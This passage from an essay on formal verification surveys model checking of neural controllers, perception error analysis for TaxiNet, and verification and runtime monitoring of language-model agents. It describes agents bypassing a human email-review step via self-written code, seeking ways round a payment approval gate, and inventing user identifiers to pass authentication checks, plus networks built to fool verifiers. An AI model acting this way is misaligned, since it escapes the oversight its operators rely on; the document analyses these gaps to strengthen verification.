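Then the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state. If we combine the network and the equations of motion into one function, this becomes a question about a single pass through that function, and the tools from VNN-COMP can answer it. The 2026 competition included 12 questions of this kind, about control tasks with two to six state variables. A second network was trained to describe the set I. Three tools decided all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A counterexample shows only that the proposed set fails, so the vehicle might still be safe.

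A similar benchmark tests whether a controller stabilises a small drone. Two tools decided all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The drone in this benchmark is itself a small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of flight. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as the network accurately models its flight, which has to be measured.

### Why "a runway image" has no formula

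All these controllers receive a handful of numbers, so a region of inputs such as "speed between 30 and 30.2" is easy to write down. Regions are much harder to describe when the input comes from a camera. Boeing has been developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the system's network, TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images of 360 by 200 pixels, each made up of 216,000 numbers.

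To prove that the network outputs "two metres left" for every image taken two metres left of the centre line, we would need a formula that picks out these images from all possible arrays of 216,000 numbers. The formula would have to cover sun and rain, tyre marks, and dirt on the lens. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it to find the aircraft's position and would hardly need the network.

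One way around this is to stay close to existing photographs and prove that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small photographs that was trained to make such proofs possible. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255 of its range. But the proofs cover only images that differ this little from a test photograph, and a low sun changes pixels by far more.

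Another approach is to model the camera's images with a second network that generates them. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins such a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 questions about whether its output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These results hold for every image the generator can produce, but nobody can tell by analysing the generator whether those include the images from the real camera.

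### Replacing the camera with error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the camera and the network from the model and put a table of error rates in their place. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and headings and counted its answers. For simplicity they divided the headings into three classes and the positions into five. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
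|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Combining these rates with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft turns the system into a Markov chain, a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a run of such a chain is to satisfy a formula, so it gives a number instead of a yes or no. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway and how likely it is to turn more than 35 degrees away from the centre line. Both queries are written P=?[F error], with a different definition of error for each.

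We can work through the first two steps of the calculation by hand. The aircraft begins on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network has misclassified "straight" as "left". This puts the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. From there, the controller turns right again with a probability of 3.7%, which in the model takes the heading past 35 degrees. The aircraft therefore breaks the heading rule within two steps with a probability of 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Real aircraft don't turn this abruptly, and the figure is high partly because the model is coarse.

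The chain stays small no matter how many parameters the network has, and PRISM analyzed a horizon of 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. With this method, engineers can also test a change to the design before they build it. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that inspects the network's internal values for signs of error. If it finds any, the system discards the image and takes another. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images, and on those the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk of breaking either rule fell.

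The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution and that the images the camera takes in operation come from the same one. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and call relaxing them challenging but important. A smaller chain shows how much the analysis depends on these assumptions.

### Two errors in a row

Suppose a vehicle takes 100 pictures on a trip. It survives a single perception error but fails if two occur in a row. Let a be the probability of an error after a correct reading, and c the probability of an error after another error. Rₙ is the probability of getting through the next n pictures without failure if the last reading was correct, and Wₙ is the same probability if the last reading was wrong. Then R₀ = W₀ = 1 and

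Rₙ = (1 − a)Rₙ₋₁ + aWₙ₋₁

Wₙ = (1 − c)Rₙ₋₁

If errors are independent and 1% of readings are wrong, then a = c = 0.01. Repeating the calculation 100 times gives R₁₀₀ = 0.9902, so the vehicle has a 0.98% chance of failing. We would expect a result close to 1%, because a trip has about one error on average and the next reading is also wrong in 1% of cases.

Now suppose that 1% of readings are still wrong overall, but that half of all errors are followed by another. To keep the overall rate at 1%, a has to satisfy 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99a, so a is about 0.00505. The first picture is wrong with a probability of 1%, and the probability of failure is

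1 − (0.99R₉₉ + 0.01W₉₉) = 22.3%

A rough estimate agrees with this. Errors now come in bunches, about half a bunch per trip, and half of the bunches contain at least two errors. That gives an average of 0.25 failures per trip, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%.

The risk is therefore more than twenty times as high, even though the network is wrong just as often. A value of 50% for c is close to the worst case. If c is 90%, the risk drops to about 9%, because the same number of errors comes in fewer, longer bunches.

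Perception errors probably occur in clusters, since a patch of glare or a dirty lens affects many pictures in a row. A test set of independently chosen pictures, however large, contains no information about c, so estimating c requires recorded sequences.

The same problem affects TaxiNet's guard. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, and the system gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of ten, the model gives a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million, that ten images in a row are all rejected. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of giving up as evidence that the mechanism works well, but the calculation treats rejections as independent, and glare that causes one rejection will probably cause the next.

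### From test images to the taxiway

The error rate of 1% is an estimate. Suppose it comes from 10 errors in 1,000 independent test images. The 95% confidence interval, from a procedure that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, is then 0.48% to 1.83%. In the chain with independent errors, the risk rises with the error rate, from 0.23% at the lower end of the interval to 3.2% at the upper end. The risk increases by a factor of 14 when the error rate increases by a factor of about four, because failure takes two errors and so its probability grows roughly with the square of the error rate. If c is 50%, the risks at the two ends are 11% and 37%.

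An analyst has to search the whole interval for c, because its ends don't always give the extreme risks. Suppose 5 out of 10 errors in a recorded sequence were followed by another. The 95% interval for c then runs from 19% to 81%. With an overall error rate of 1%, these two values give risks of 14% and 15%, both lower than the 22% risk in the middle of the interval.

This search is hard for realistic chains with many uncertain probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the TaxiNet chain, but they could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. They also left out every transition that did not occur in the test data. The network never read a left heading as "right" in 2,101 images, so the chain treats this error as impossible. But the data are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.14%, and this rare error could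 be the most dangerous kind.

A confidence interval also covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images, not the differences between those images and the ones seen in operation. Suppose the test photographs show a dry taxiway, and on a wet one the network is wrong 5% of the time instead of 1%. Even if the errors are independent, the risk per trip rises from 1% to 21%. Ten times as many photographs of the dry taxiway would narrow the interval around 1%, making an estimate that is wrong for the wet taxiway look more certain.

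*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), the report of an expert meeting in March 2026, still lists such shifts among the challenges that verification has to address. It adds that strong guarantees are difficult because suitable ways to model these systems are lacking. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found limited real-world validation. For a system like TaxiNet, such validation would mean recording image sequences on many taxiways and in different weather, and checking whether errors are as frequent, and as independent of each other, as assumed in the chain.

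## What has been proved about language-model agents?

A language-model agent is harder to model than TaxiNet. Its input is text of any length, such as emails, web pages and its own earlier messages, and its output is text that the surrounding software turns into a tool call. Model checking requires specifying which steps can follow each state, so a modeller must assume something about the language model's outputs. Researchers have queried the language model in every state, assumed that it could produce any output, or estimated from logs how often it produces each one.

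### Asking for an answer in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked five small open language models on three simple tasks. In one, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a lake divided into a four-by-four grid, with cells numbered 0 to 15 row by row. It must get from cell 0 to a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways.

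The lake is a Markov decision process, a transition system in which an agent chooses an action and fixed probabilities then determine the next state. The procedure starts in cell 0 with a prompt that explains the task and gives the current position. Suppose the language model answers "right". The software reads this as an action and adds the cells that can follow, which are 1, 4 and 0 itself (an agent that slips towards the edge stays where it is). It then asks about cells 1 and 4, and continues until no new cells appear. If I turns a state into a prompt, f is the language model and O extracts an action from its answer, the agent's choice in state s is

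π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

Once every choice is fixed, only the probabilities of slipping remain, which gives a Markov chain like the one for TaxiNet. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the result for a network trained on each task by trial and error.

| Task | Failure | States reached | Probability of failure for the five language models | Trained network |
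|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls into a hole | 4 to 17 | 0, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Loses all money and shares | 48 to 691 | 0, 0, 0, 0.15, no result | 0 |

Mistral 7B produced the zero for Frozen Lake, and its chain has only four states. On this map, an agent can stay within four cells and avoid the holes only by answering "up" every time. It then slides back and forth along the top edge and never reaches the frisbee. Like a payment gate that never approves a payment, it is safe because it does nothing useful. A second query for the probability of reaching the frisbee would have revealed this.

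The results also depend on the prompt, and a different one could change any of the numbers. They depend too on the software that reads the answers. In the taxi task, two answers from one language model contained no valid action, and the software has to replace such answers with a default.

These language models are weak by current standards, and newer ones would probably cross the lake more safely. The method's requirements are a bigger obstacle. Because the procedure queries the language model only once per state, the language model must always give the same answer to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the random seed. Suppose a language model answers "up" in cell 1 during the check, but "down" on one in ten later trips. The real agent can then fall into the hole in cell 5, although the chain contains no such step. A checker could include every answer with its probability,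 but the software that ran the language models didn't provide those probabilities.

The agent must also be memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Most agents that use tools read the whole conversation so far, so each possible conversation would have to count as a separate state. If each of 20 tool calls can return one of ten results, there are 10²⁰ conversations. Even a problem with 17 states can take hours. One language model that reasons at length before it answers needed more than four hours for Frozen Lake and hit the five-hour limit on the stock market problem.

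### Allowing any answer

A modeller can also over-approximate the language model by allowing every answer. Let W be the workflow, L the language model and Any a component that can give every possible answer. If P is a property of all runs, a proof about W and Any covers every language model:

Runs(W ∥ L) ⊆ Runs(W ∥ Any) ⊆ P

This is the strongest guarantee available for an agent. It still holds if the company switches to a new language model, or if a malicious email takes control of the current one. The check also takes little computation, because a workflow may have only a dozen steps, however large the language model is.

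But P can only concern the workflow, because the model contains no information about the answers. A checker can prove that a person reviews each email before it is sent, but not that the email is truthful. It also can't prove that the agent will ever finish a task, since a component that may do anything may also repeat the same steps forever.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for four widely used frameworks for building agents. The tool extracts from a program a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human review. It treats every branch as one the agent could take. It looks for structural defects, then checks rules about the order of steps by searching the graph together with a small automaton, as in the search for a *pay* before any *approve*.

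Of 18 test workflows, 5 had structural defects and 10 had no human approval step (27% and 55% in the paper). One of the faulty workflows sorts incoming emails and drafts replies, but nothing connects the step that drafts ordinary replies to the step that sends them. Agentproof prints the path to this dead end. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the shares don't indicate how often real workflows are faulty. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, while the test workflows had 5 to 12 nodes.

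In one workflow, Agentproof searched every path and found a draft email that no person reviewed. Ten random runs of the same workflow had missed it.

The figure for human approval comes from a weak version of the rule, which a workflow passed if it contained any human step, even one on a branch unrelated to the dangerous tool. Agentproof also offers a stricter check, which deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a path still leads to the dangerous tool. If no path does, every run that reaches the tool must first pass through a human step. This guarantee has the same form as "no payment before some approval".

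Some of the ordering rules are also weaker than their names suggest. The "deploy approval" rule requires an approval *after* each deployment and before the next one, so an agent that deploys new software and then asks for permission obeys the rule.

The proofs also assume that the graph matches the program. Agentproof identifies human steps in LangGraph, one of the frameworks, by the word "human" in their names. It would miss a step called "manager_review", which at worst causes a false alarm. It might also classify a language-model step called "humanize_reply" as a human reviewer, and could then approve an unsafe workflow.

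*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as a component that may return anything, and supplies 23 templates for temporal-logic rules, such as one that forbids sending an email after deleting something. But the experiments only checked recorded runs of an agent in 15 invented scenarios. A recorded run contains only the answers the language model gave in that run, so checking it proves nothing about other answers the model could have given. At finding violations in the recordings, the temporal-logic analysis scored 86.7%, compared with 80% for checking each action on its own, a difference of only one scenario.

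### Checking a plan before the agent acts

If an agent writes down its whole plan first, a checker can examine the plan instead of the language model. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans for a set of planning problems into transition systems, and the goals into LTL. The model checker NuSMV then decided whether each plan worked. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%. This score combines the precision p, here the share of accepted plans that were valid, with the recall r, the share of valid plans that NuSMV accepted:

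F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Precision was 99.4% and recall was 93.3%. These figures exclude the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV gave no verdict, usually because GPT-5 had made a syntax error.

Nobody checked systematically whether the transition systems described the problems correctly. A faulty translation can still produce the right verdict. For example, if it leaves out a condition that a valid plan meets, NuSMV still accepts the plan. Ramani and colleagues noticed that some translations passed even though they didn't fully reflect the original plan.

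When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 answered in every case, with an F1 score of 99.7%. Using the model checker therefore made the verdicts less accurate on these problems. It also gave no guarantee about the plans themselves, because its proofs covered only translations of the plans, and those translations had not been checked.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) relies more on people. A language model drafts the formal rules, and a person compares them with the written policy clause by clause. For each task, the language model then writes a plan as a small program with branches, and the verifier Dafny checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. In one example, an airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The plan checks the booking time but not whether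 any flights were taken, so Dafny rejects it.

The rules can also connect the details of different calls. The agent can cancel only a reservation that it has already checked, which resembles the "matching approval" version of the payments rule. A refund amount must come from the reservation record, so the agent can't make it up.

An agent may depart from its plan, and Dafny sometimes fails to prove every rule within the allowed number of attempts. A monitor therefore checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any call that would break a rule. On 207 tasks with four language models, the agents broke none of the formal rules, while the best alternative methods followed them in at most 93% of cases. The agents also completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternatives.

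The monitor alone is enough to explain the absence of violations, because it works whatever the language model does. The proof about the plan helps the agent complete the task, because after a blocked call the agent can look at the plan to find a permitted way to continue.

### Estimating behaviour from logs

A company that has used an agent for months has records of what the agent did. If an analyst can sort the recorded situations into states, the share of times that one state followed another can serve as the probability of that transition in a Markov chain.

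Suppose the payments agent's logs contain 400 refusals by the finance manager. After 300 of them the agent gave up, after 96 it asked again, and after 4 it looked for a way to pay without the gate. If the manager refuses half of the repeated requests, the probability x that a refused agent eventually looks for a way round the gate is

x = 0.01 + 0.24 × 0.5 × x

which gives x ≈ 1.1%.

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only one, on a system called ProbGuard, uses such a model. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and raises a warning when a violation becomes too likely. In tests with automated driving, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

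A chain like this can estimate how often something goes wrong, which a proof about the workflow can't. But the equation uses the same probabilities after a third refusal as after the first, although an agent that has failed three times may be more likely to try something else. As with TaxiNet, the chain gives probability zero to anything missing from the data, although an action that never followed any of the 400 refusals could follow up to about 0.7% of refusals in the long run. The logs come from ordinary use of one language model, so the estimates don't carry over to its successor or to emails an attacker designs to provoke rare behaviour.

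### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A monitor can prevent every unsafe action by blocking all actions, so it makes sense to count the tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues call the share of such tasks the safe success rate. They describe a study on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. Blocked agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, the monitor blocked those attempts too, and the agents got stuck.

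These figures come from one study of two fairly small open language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated it. Models this small might fail many of the tasks even without a monitor.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on tasks from the same benchmark. The paper's system enforces rules such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order". When the language model proposes a forbidden call, the system gives it feedback and makes it try again. With this system, no run broke a rule, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

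The language models in the two studies differ too much for a fair comparison of the monitors. Still, an agent probably does better when the system helps it find a permitted action than when the system only refuses its request. Even in the study with better results, GPT-5 failed about 29% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 25%.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine central claims in this field, using a scale from medical research. They rated the evidence "moderate" for two claims, "very low" for seven and "high" for none. A "very low" rating means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The two moderate claims, neither of which is about a verified agent, are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models write well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of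 the time. The claims rated "very low" include those about Agentproof's speed, ProbGuard's warnings and the low safe success rates.

Grades like these suit measurements better than theorems. The proof that Agentproof's search covers every path in a graph doesn't need to be replicated. But whether Agentproof finds the faults that matter in real workflows has to be measured, and a test on 18 workflows with planted defects can't establish that.

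None of the studies applied model checking to long, realistic tasks. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas fixing a fault in a large program can take an agent hundreds. Teams of agents are even harder to verify. The two studies that dealt with several agents merged them into a single automaton. In general, no algorithm can decide what a group of agents can bring about together if each remembers everything it has seen but can't see the others' internal states. Language-model agents are usually in this position.

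The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies in May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant papers the review had missed. Its grading started from "high", while the medical guidelines start from "low" for observational studies. Dantas and colleagues suggest that stricter readers lower every grade by one level, which would leave no claim above "low".

### An agent that writes new code

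Most of these results assume a fixed list of actions. Suppose a company requires a person to review every email before it goes out, but its agent also has a tool for running code. The agent could write its own function for sending emails and bypass the company's controlled email tool, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes.

Gross and colleagues' method accepts only actions from a list. If the language model answers with a program, the software substitutes a default action or reports an error. The deployed agent would run the program, so the result does not apply to that agent.

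In a workflow graph, the program appears only as the step "run code". The automaton finds no "send email" step there, so the checker reports that the rule holds even though the program sends unreviewed emails. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees lapse if an agent changes its workflow while running. They suggest checking the new graph, but that wouldn't help here because the graph stays the same. Monitors that check calls to listed tools have the same gap, since "run code" is one call whatever the program does.

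A modeller can close the gap by assuming that "run code" may do anything, including sending an email. A human must then review every program before it runs, and must understand the code well enough to notice a hidden email. Alternatively, the company can run the code in a sandbox without network access or passwords, so that "run code" can no longer send emails. The original proof then applies again if the sandbox has no holes, which is the difficult part to prove. Whether such a proof could also cover a general-purpose AI is a separate question.

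A Markov chain learned from logs contains no step for the new function until the agent has used it. Even then, if the log records only "run code", the analyst can't tell whether the agent sent an email or did a calculation. The analyst could also record network traffic, but the first unreviewed email would appear in the log only after it was sent.

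## How can a deployed system be shown to match its model?

The proof about the payments model carries over to the real gate if every run of the gate is also a run of the model. Engineers can prove this, test it or assume it, and readers can't tell which they did from the phrase "formally verified". Keles complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use the phrase for many different things.

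### Proving the compiled program itself

The most direct method is to prove the property of the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, which requires no separate model of the program. As Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025) explain, a proof about source code may still depend on the compiler and on hand-written assembly code, and a fault in either can make the running program behave differently. A proof about the instructions relies only on a description of the processor and, for most programs, of the operating system.

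In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They used theorem proving, not model checking. The language model Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step, so a mistake by Claude could make a proof fail, but the kernel would not accept a faulty one.

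The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and waiting for it to crash. Each test calls a library through a small program, its entry point. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems of the form

for every input x shorter than 64 MB: the program, given x, exits normally

Here "normally" means without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the results and their conditions. Fuzzing could not establish such a theorem, because there are too many inputs to try. There are 2¹²⁸ inputs of just 16 bytes, and a machine testing a million per second would need about 10²⁵ years to test them all.

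The theorems are about a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor, a Linux system that behaves as described and a fixed amount of memory. The program runs in a single thread and contains a copy of all the library code it uses. Real systems often differ from this model. Most phones and laptops have other processors, so they run different instructions, which another part of the compiler produced. A server may use a library from several threads at once, and two threads that change the same memory can cause a crash that could not happen in a single-threaded run. An application can call functions that none of the 239 entry points reach.

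The property is weak, since a payment gate that sends money to anyone who asks would satisfy it as long as the gate didn't crash. Claude proved a stronger property of the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, that it conforms to a published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where a library needed a repair, the theorem presumably covers the repaired version and not the copies already installed. Claude could not prove some entry points, so the 239 successes don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

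The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq's kernel checks these lines, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the definitions of the processor, of Linux and of "exits normally". A mistake in those definitions would mean the theorem was true of a different machine from the intended one. Anthropic is publishing previously unpublished trusted components and has invited others to check the work.

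RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the processor family in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published end-to-end proof of an x86 program running under Linux, including the standard C library inside the program.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, from November 2026, proves deeper properties of a single product. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and adds that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole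 library.

Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents found the proofs in four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) describes a test in which the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification isn't empty, though two bugs are a small sample. People had to review only about 1% of the code base, but that is still 65,000 lines if it means 1% of the 6.5 million lines of proof.

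These results matter for AI because the approval gate or sandbox around a language-model agent is ordinary software. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in the shim layer, which a proof about the whole compiled program would cover. Such a proof would catch Verdi's crash on an incomplete request if the model of Linux allows a read to return only part of a request.

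### Proving that the code refines the model

Engineers who have already checked a small model may want to keep that result. They can then prove that the code refines the model, which means that the model allows everything the code does. The usual proof needs a function h that assigns to each state s of the code the model state that it represents. It has two parts:

- h maps every initial state of the code to an initial state of the model.
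- Whenever the code can step from s to s′, either the model has a step from h(s) to h(s′) with the same event, or the step is internal and h(s) = h(s′).

Internal steps are those that the model leaves out, such as writing to a log. If both conditions hold, then by induction every run of the code follows a run of the model, so safety properties about the model's events carry over to the code. Liveness properties need a further argument, because code that takes internal steps forever also meets both conditions.

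In the repaired payments model, *pay* turns off both bits and leads back to idle. Suppose the program keeps the two bits on disk and makes a payment in two steps: it sends the order to the bank and notes in memory that it has done so, then turns off the bits on disk. Let h read the bits from the disk, but treat them as off if the note is in memory. The first step then matches the model's *pay*, and the second changes nothing in the model.

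Now suppose the power can fail between the two steps. The note in memory then disappears while both bits on disk are still on. Under h, the program has moved from idle to cleared, which is not a step in the model. The refinement proof fails here because of a real bug: after the restart, the program would send the order again. Saving the note to disk before sending the order would prevent the second payment, but if the power failed between those two steps, the company would never pay the bill.

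A refinement proof about source code still relies on the compiler, the processor and the operating system working correctly. It also can reveal a bug caused by a power failure only if the description of the computer includes power failures.

### Translating the code into a model

A tool can also generate the model from the source code. If somebody has proved that the tool's output always behaves like its input, a theorem about the generated model also holds for the code. Without such a proof, applying the theorem to the code requires trusting that the tool translated it correctly.

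SP1 produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In May 2026 a bug came to light in SP1, although a number of its parts had proofs in Lean. The Ethereum Foundation has listed what those proofs rely on, including the tools that translate parts of SP1 and the official RISC-V description into Lean, the theorem statements and their hypotheses, and any processing of the code after the translation.

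The translation must also be updated when the code changes, or the proof will apply only to an old version. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a project that translates part of Binder, a Linux driver that lets Android apps communicate, into Lean. The head of the Rust-for-Linux project asked whether the developers could maintain the translation over time or had only translated the code once.

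Programmers can also write a program in Lean, prove it correct and then compile it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend on. A proof about the compiled program would have had to cover that code too.

### Replaying runs and sampling tests

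Without a proof, engineers can compare the program with the model one run at a time. The program logs its events, and a checker looks for a run of the model that produces the same log. In the repaired payments model, the log *request, approve, pay, pay* fails at the fourth event. Logs usually leave out some of the program's variables, so the checker tracks every model state that fits the log so far and reports a mismatch when none is left.

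If a program's log doesn't match the model, either the model describes the program incorrectly or the log is wrong. A match shows only that the model allows the logged run, and it means little if the model is too permissive. A model in which any event can follow any other matches every log, but a model checker can't prove anything useful about it.

Recorded runs mostly come from ordinary use, so they rarely include a power failure at the worst moment. Testers can create such situations deliberately, but many tests compare only the final results and miss differences in the intermediate steps. Tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the software and the model agreed on all of McCann's 70,000 random inputs, they could still disagree on up to about one input in 23,000, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to inputs chosen in the same random way, so it doesn't cover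 inputs chosen by an attacker.

### When a language model writes the model

Writing a model by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have a language model write one from the code. The benchmark *SysMoBench* (2026) tests this on real systems, including Etcd and ZooKeeper, which help groups of servers agree on shared data. The resulting models had nearly perfect syntax but scored about 46% on conformance to the systems' behaviour.

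Etcd and ZooKeeper are both based on protocols with well-known published descriptions. A language model may therefore write a formal model of the published protocol and leave out the programmers' changes. A proof about that formal model may then not apply to the real system.

A faulty model can still help find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each one in the real code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalized the code of a software kit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which parallel processes act). They accept that the bugs were real, but add that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A programmer can't confirm a proof by looking at one place in the code, as they can with a bug.

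Somebody therefore has to read the definitions the language model wrote. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was harder than producing the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were difficult to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a human auditor could follow them.

### Rounding in neural networks

For a neural network, even the arithmetic can differ between the proof and the deployed system. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of the operations can change the answer. In single precision, a common number format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. This gives

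(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1. A verifier that adds in the second order will conclude that the sum is exactly 1, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But if the deployed computer adds in the first order, it gets 0, outside the proven bounds. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

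Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain the output the deployed computer produces. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this attack. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network that passes verification but misbehaves on the customer's hardware.

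A network that nobody has tampered with is unlikely to contain such extreme sums, but small rounding errors can still change its decision when two outputs are nearly equal. In ACAS Xu, for example, such an error can turn "weak left" into "weak right" if those two advisories are almost tied for the lowest score.

One remedy is to fix the order and precision of every operation and prove the property for that exact calculation, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. Bak and Tran run the network on every rounded input, which avoids the difficulty only if the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic the same way as the computer that ran the check.

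### Watching the assumptions after release

Some assumptions can't be proved before release, and others may stop being true later, so a runtime monitor has to check the assumptions as well as the property. If the payments agent bypasses the gate, a monitor on the gate reports no violation. The company could detect such a payment by comparing its bank statement with the gate's log. A transfer without a matching *pay* shows that something other than the gate can use the credentials.

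The gate can block a forbidden payment before it happens, but a bank statement can reveal a failed assumption only after the money has gone, so the response has to limit further damage, for example by cancelling the credentials. Other assumptions leave no direct trace. To find out whether the finance manager still reads requests before approving them, the company might occasionally send a faulty one and see whether the manager approves it.

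*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes rules for what an agent should do when a check does not pass. Each mandatory check returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and the agent may act only if all of them pass. Otherwise it tries again, switches to another component, asks a person, waits in a safe state or stops. For example, if an agent is preparing a medication order and the patient's medication list is out of date, it first has to refresh the list and then ask a clinician. If no clinician is available in time, the agent waits or stops, and never treats silence as approval.

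A common alternative is to add up weighted risk signals and let the agent act if the total is below a threshold. A signal whose weight is below the threshold can never block an action on its own. Zabolotnii tested this on 174 invented cases involving a coding agent. With the example weights, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions that the system should have blocked. When the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single signal blocks the action, and the rule gave the same results as requiring every check to pass.

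But requiring every check to pass can't block a bad action if the check for it is missing. A language model from another company, without access to the checks, wrote 124 more cases. The strict rule allowed 35 of the 79 bad actions among them. Similarly, a monitor can't check an assumption that nobody has written down.

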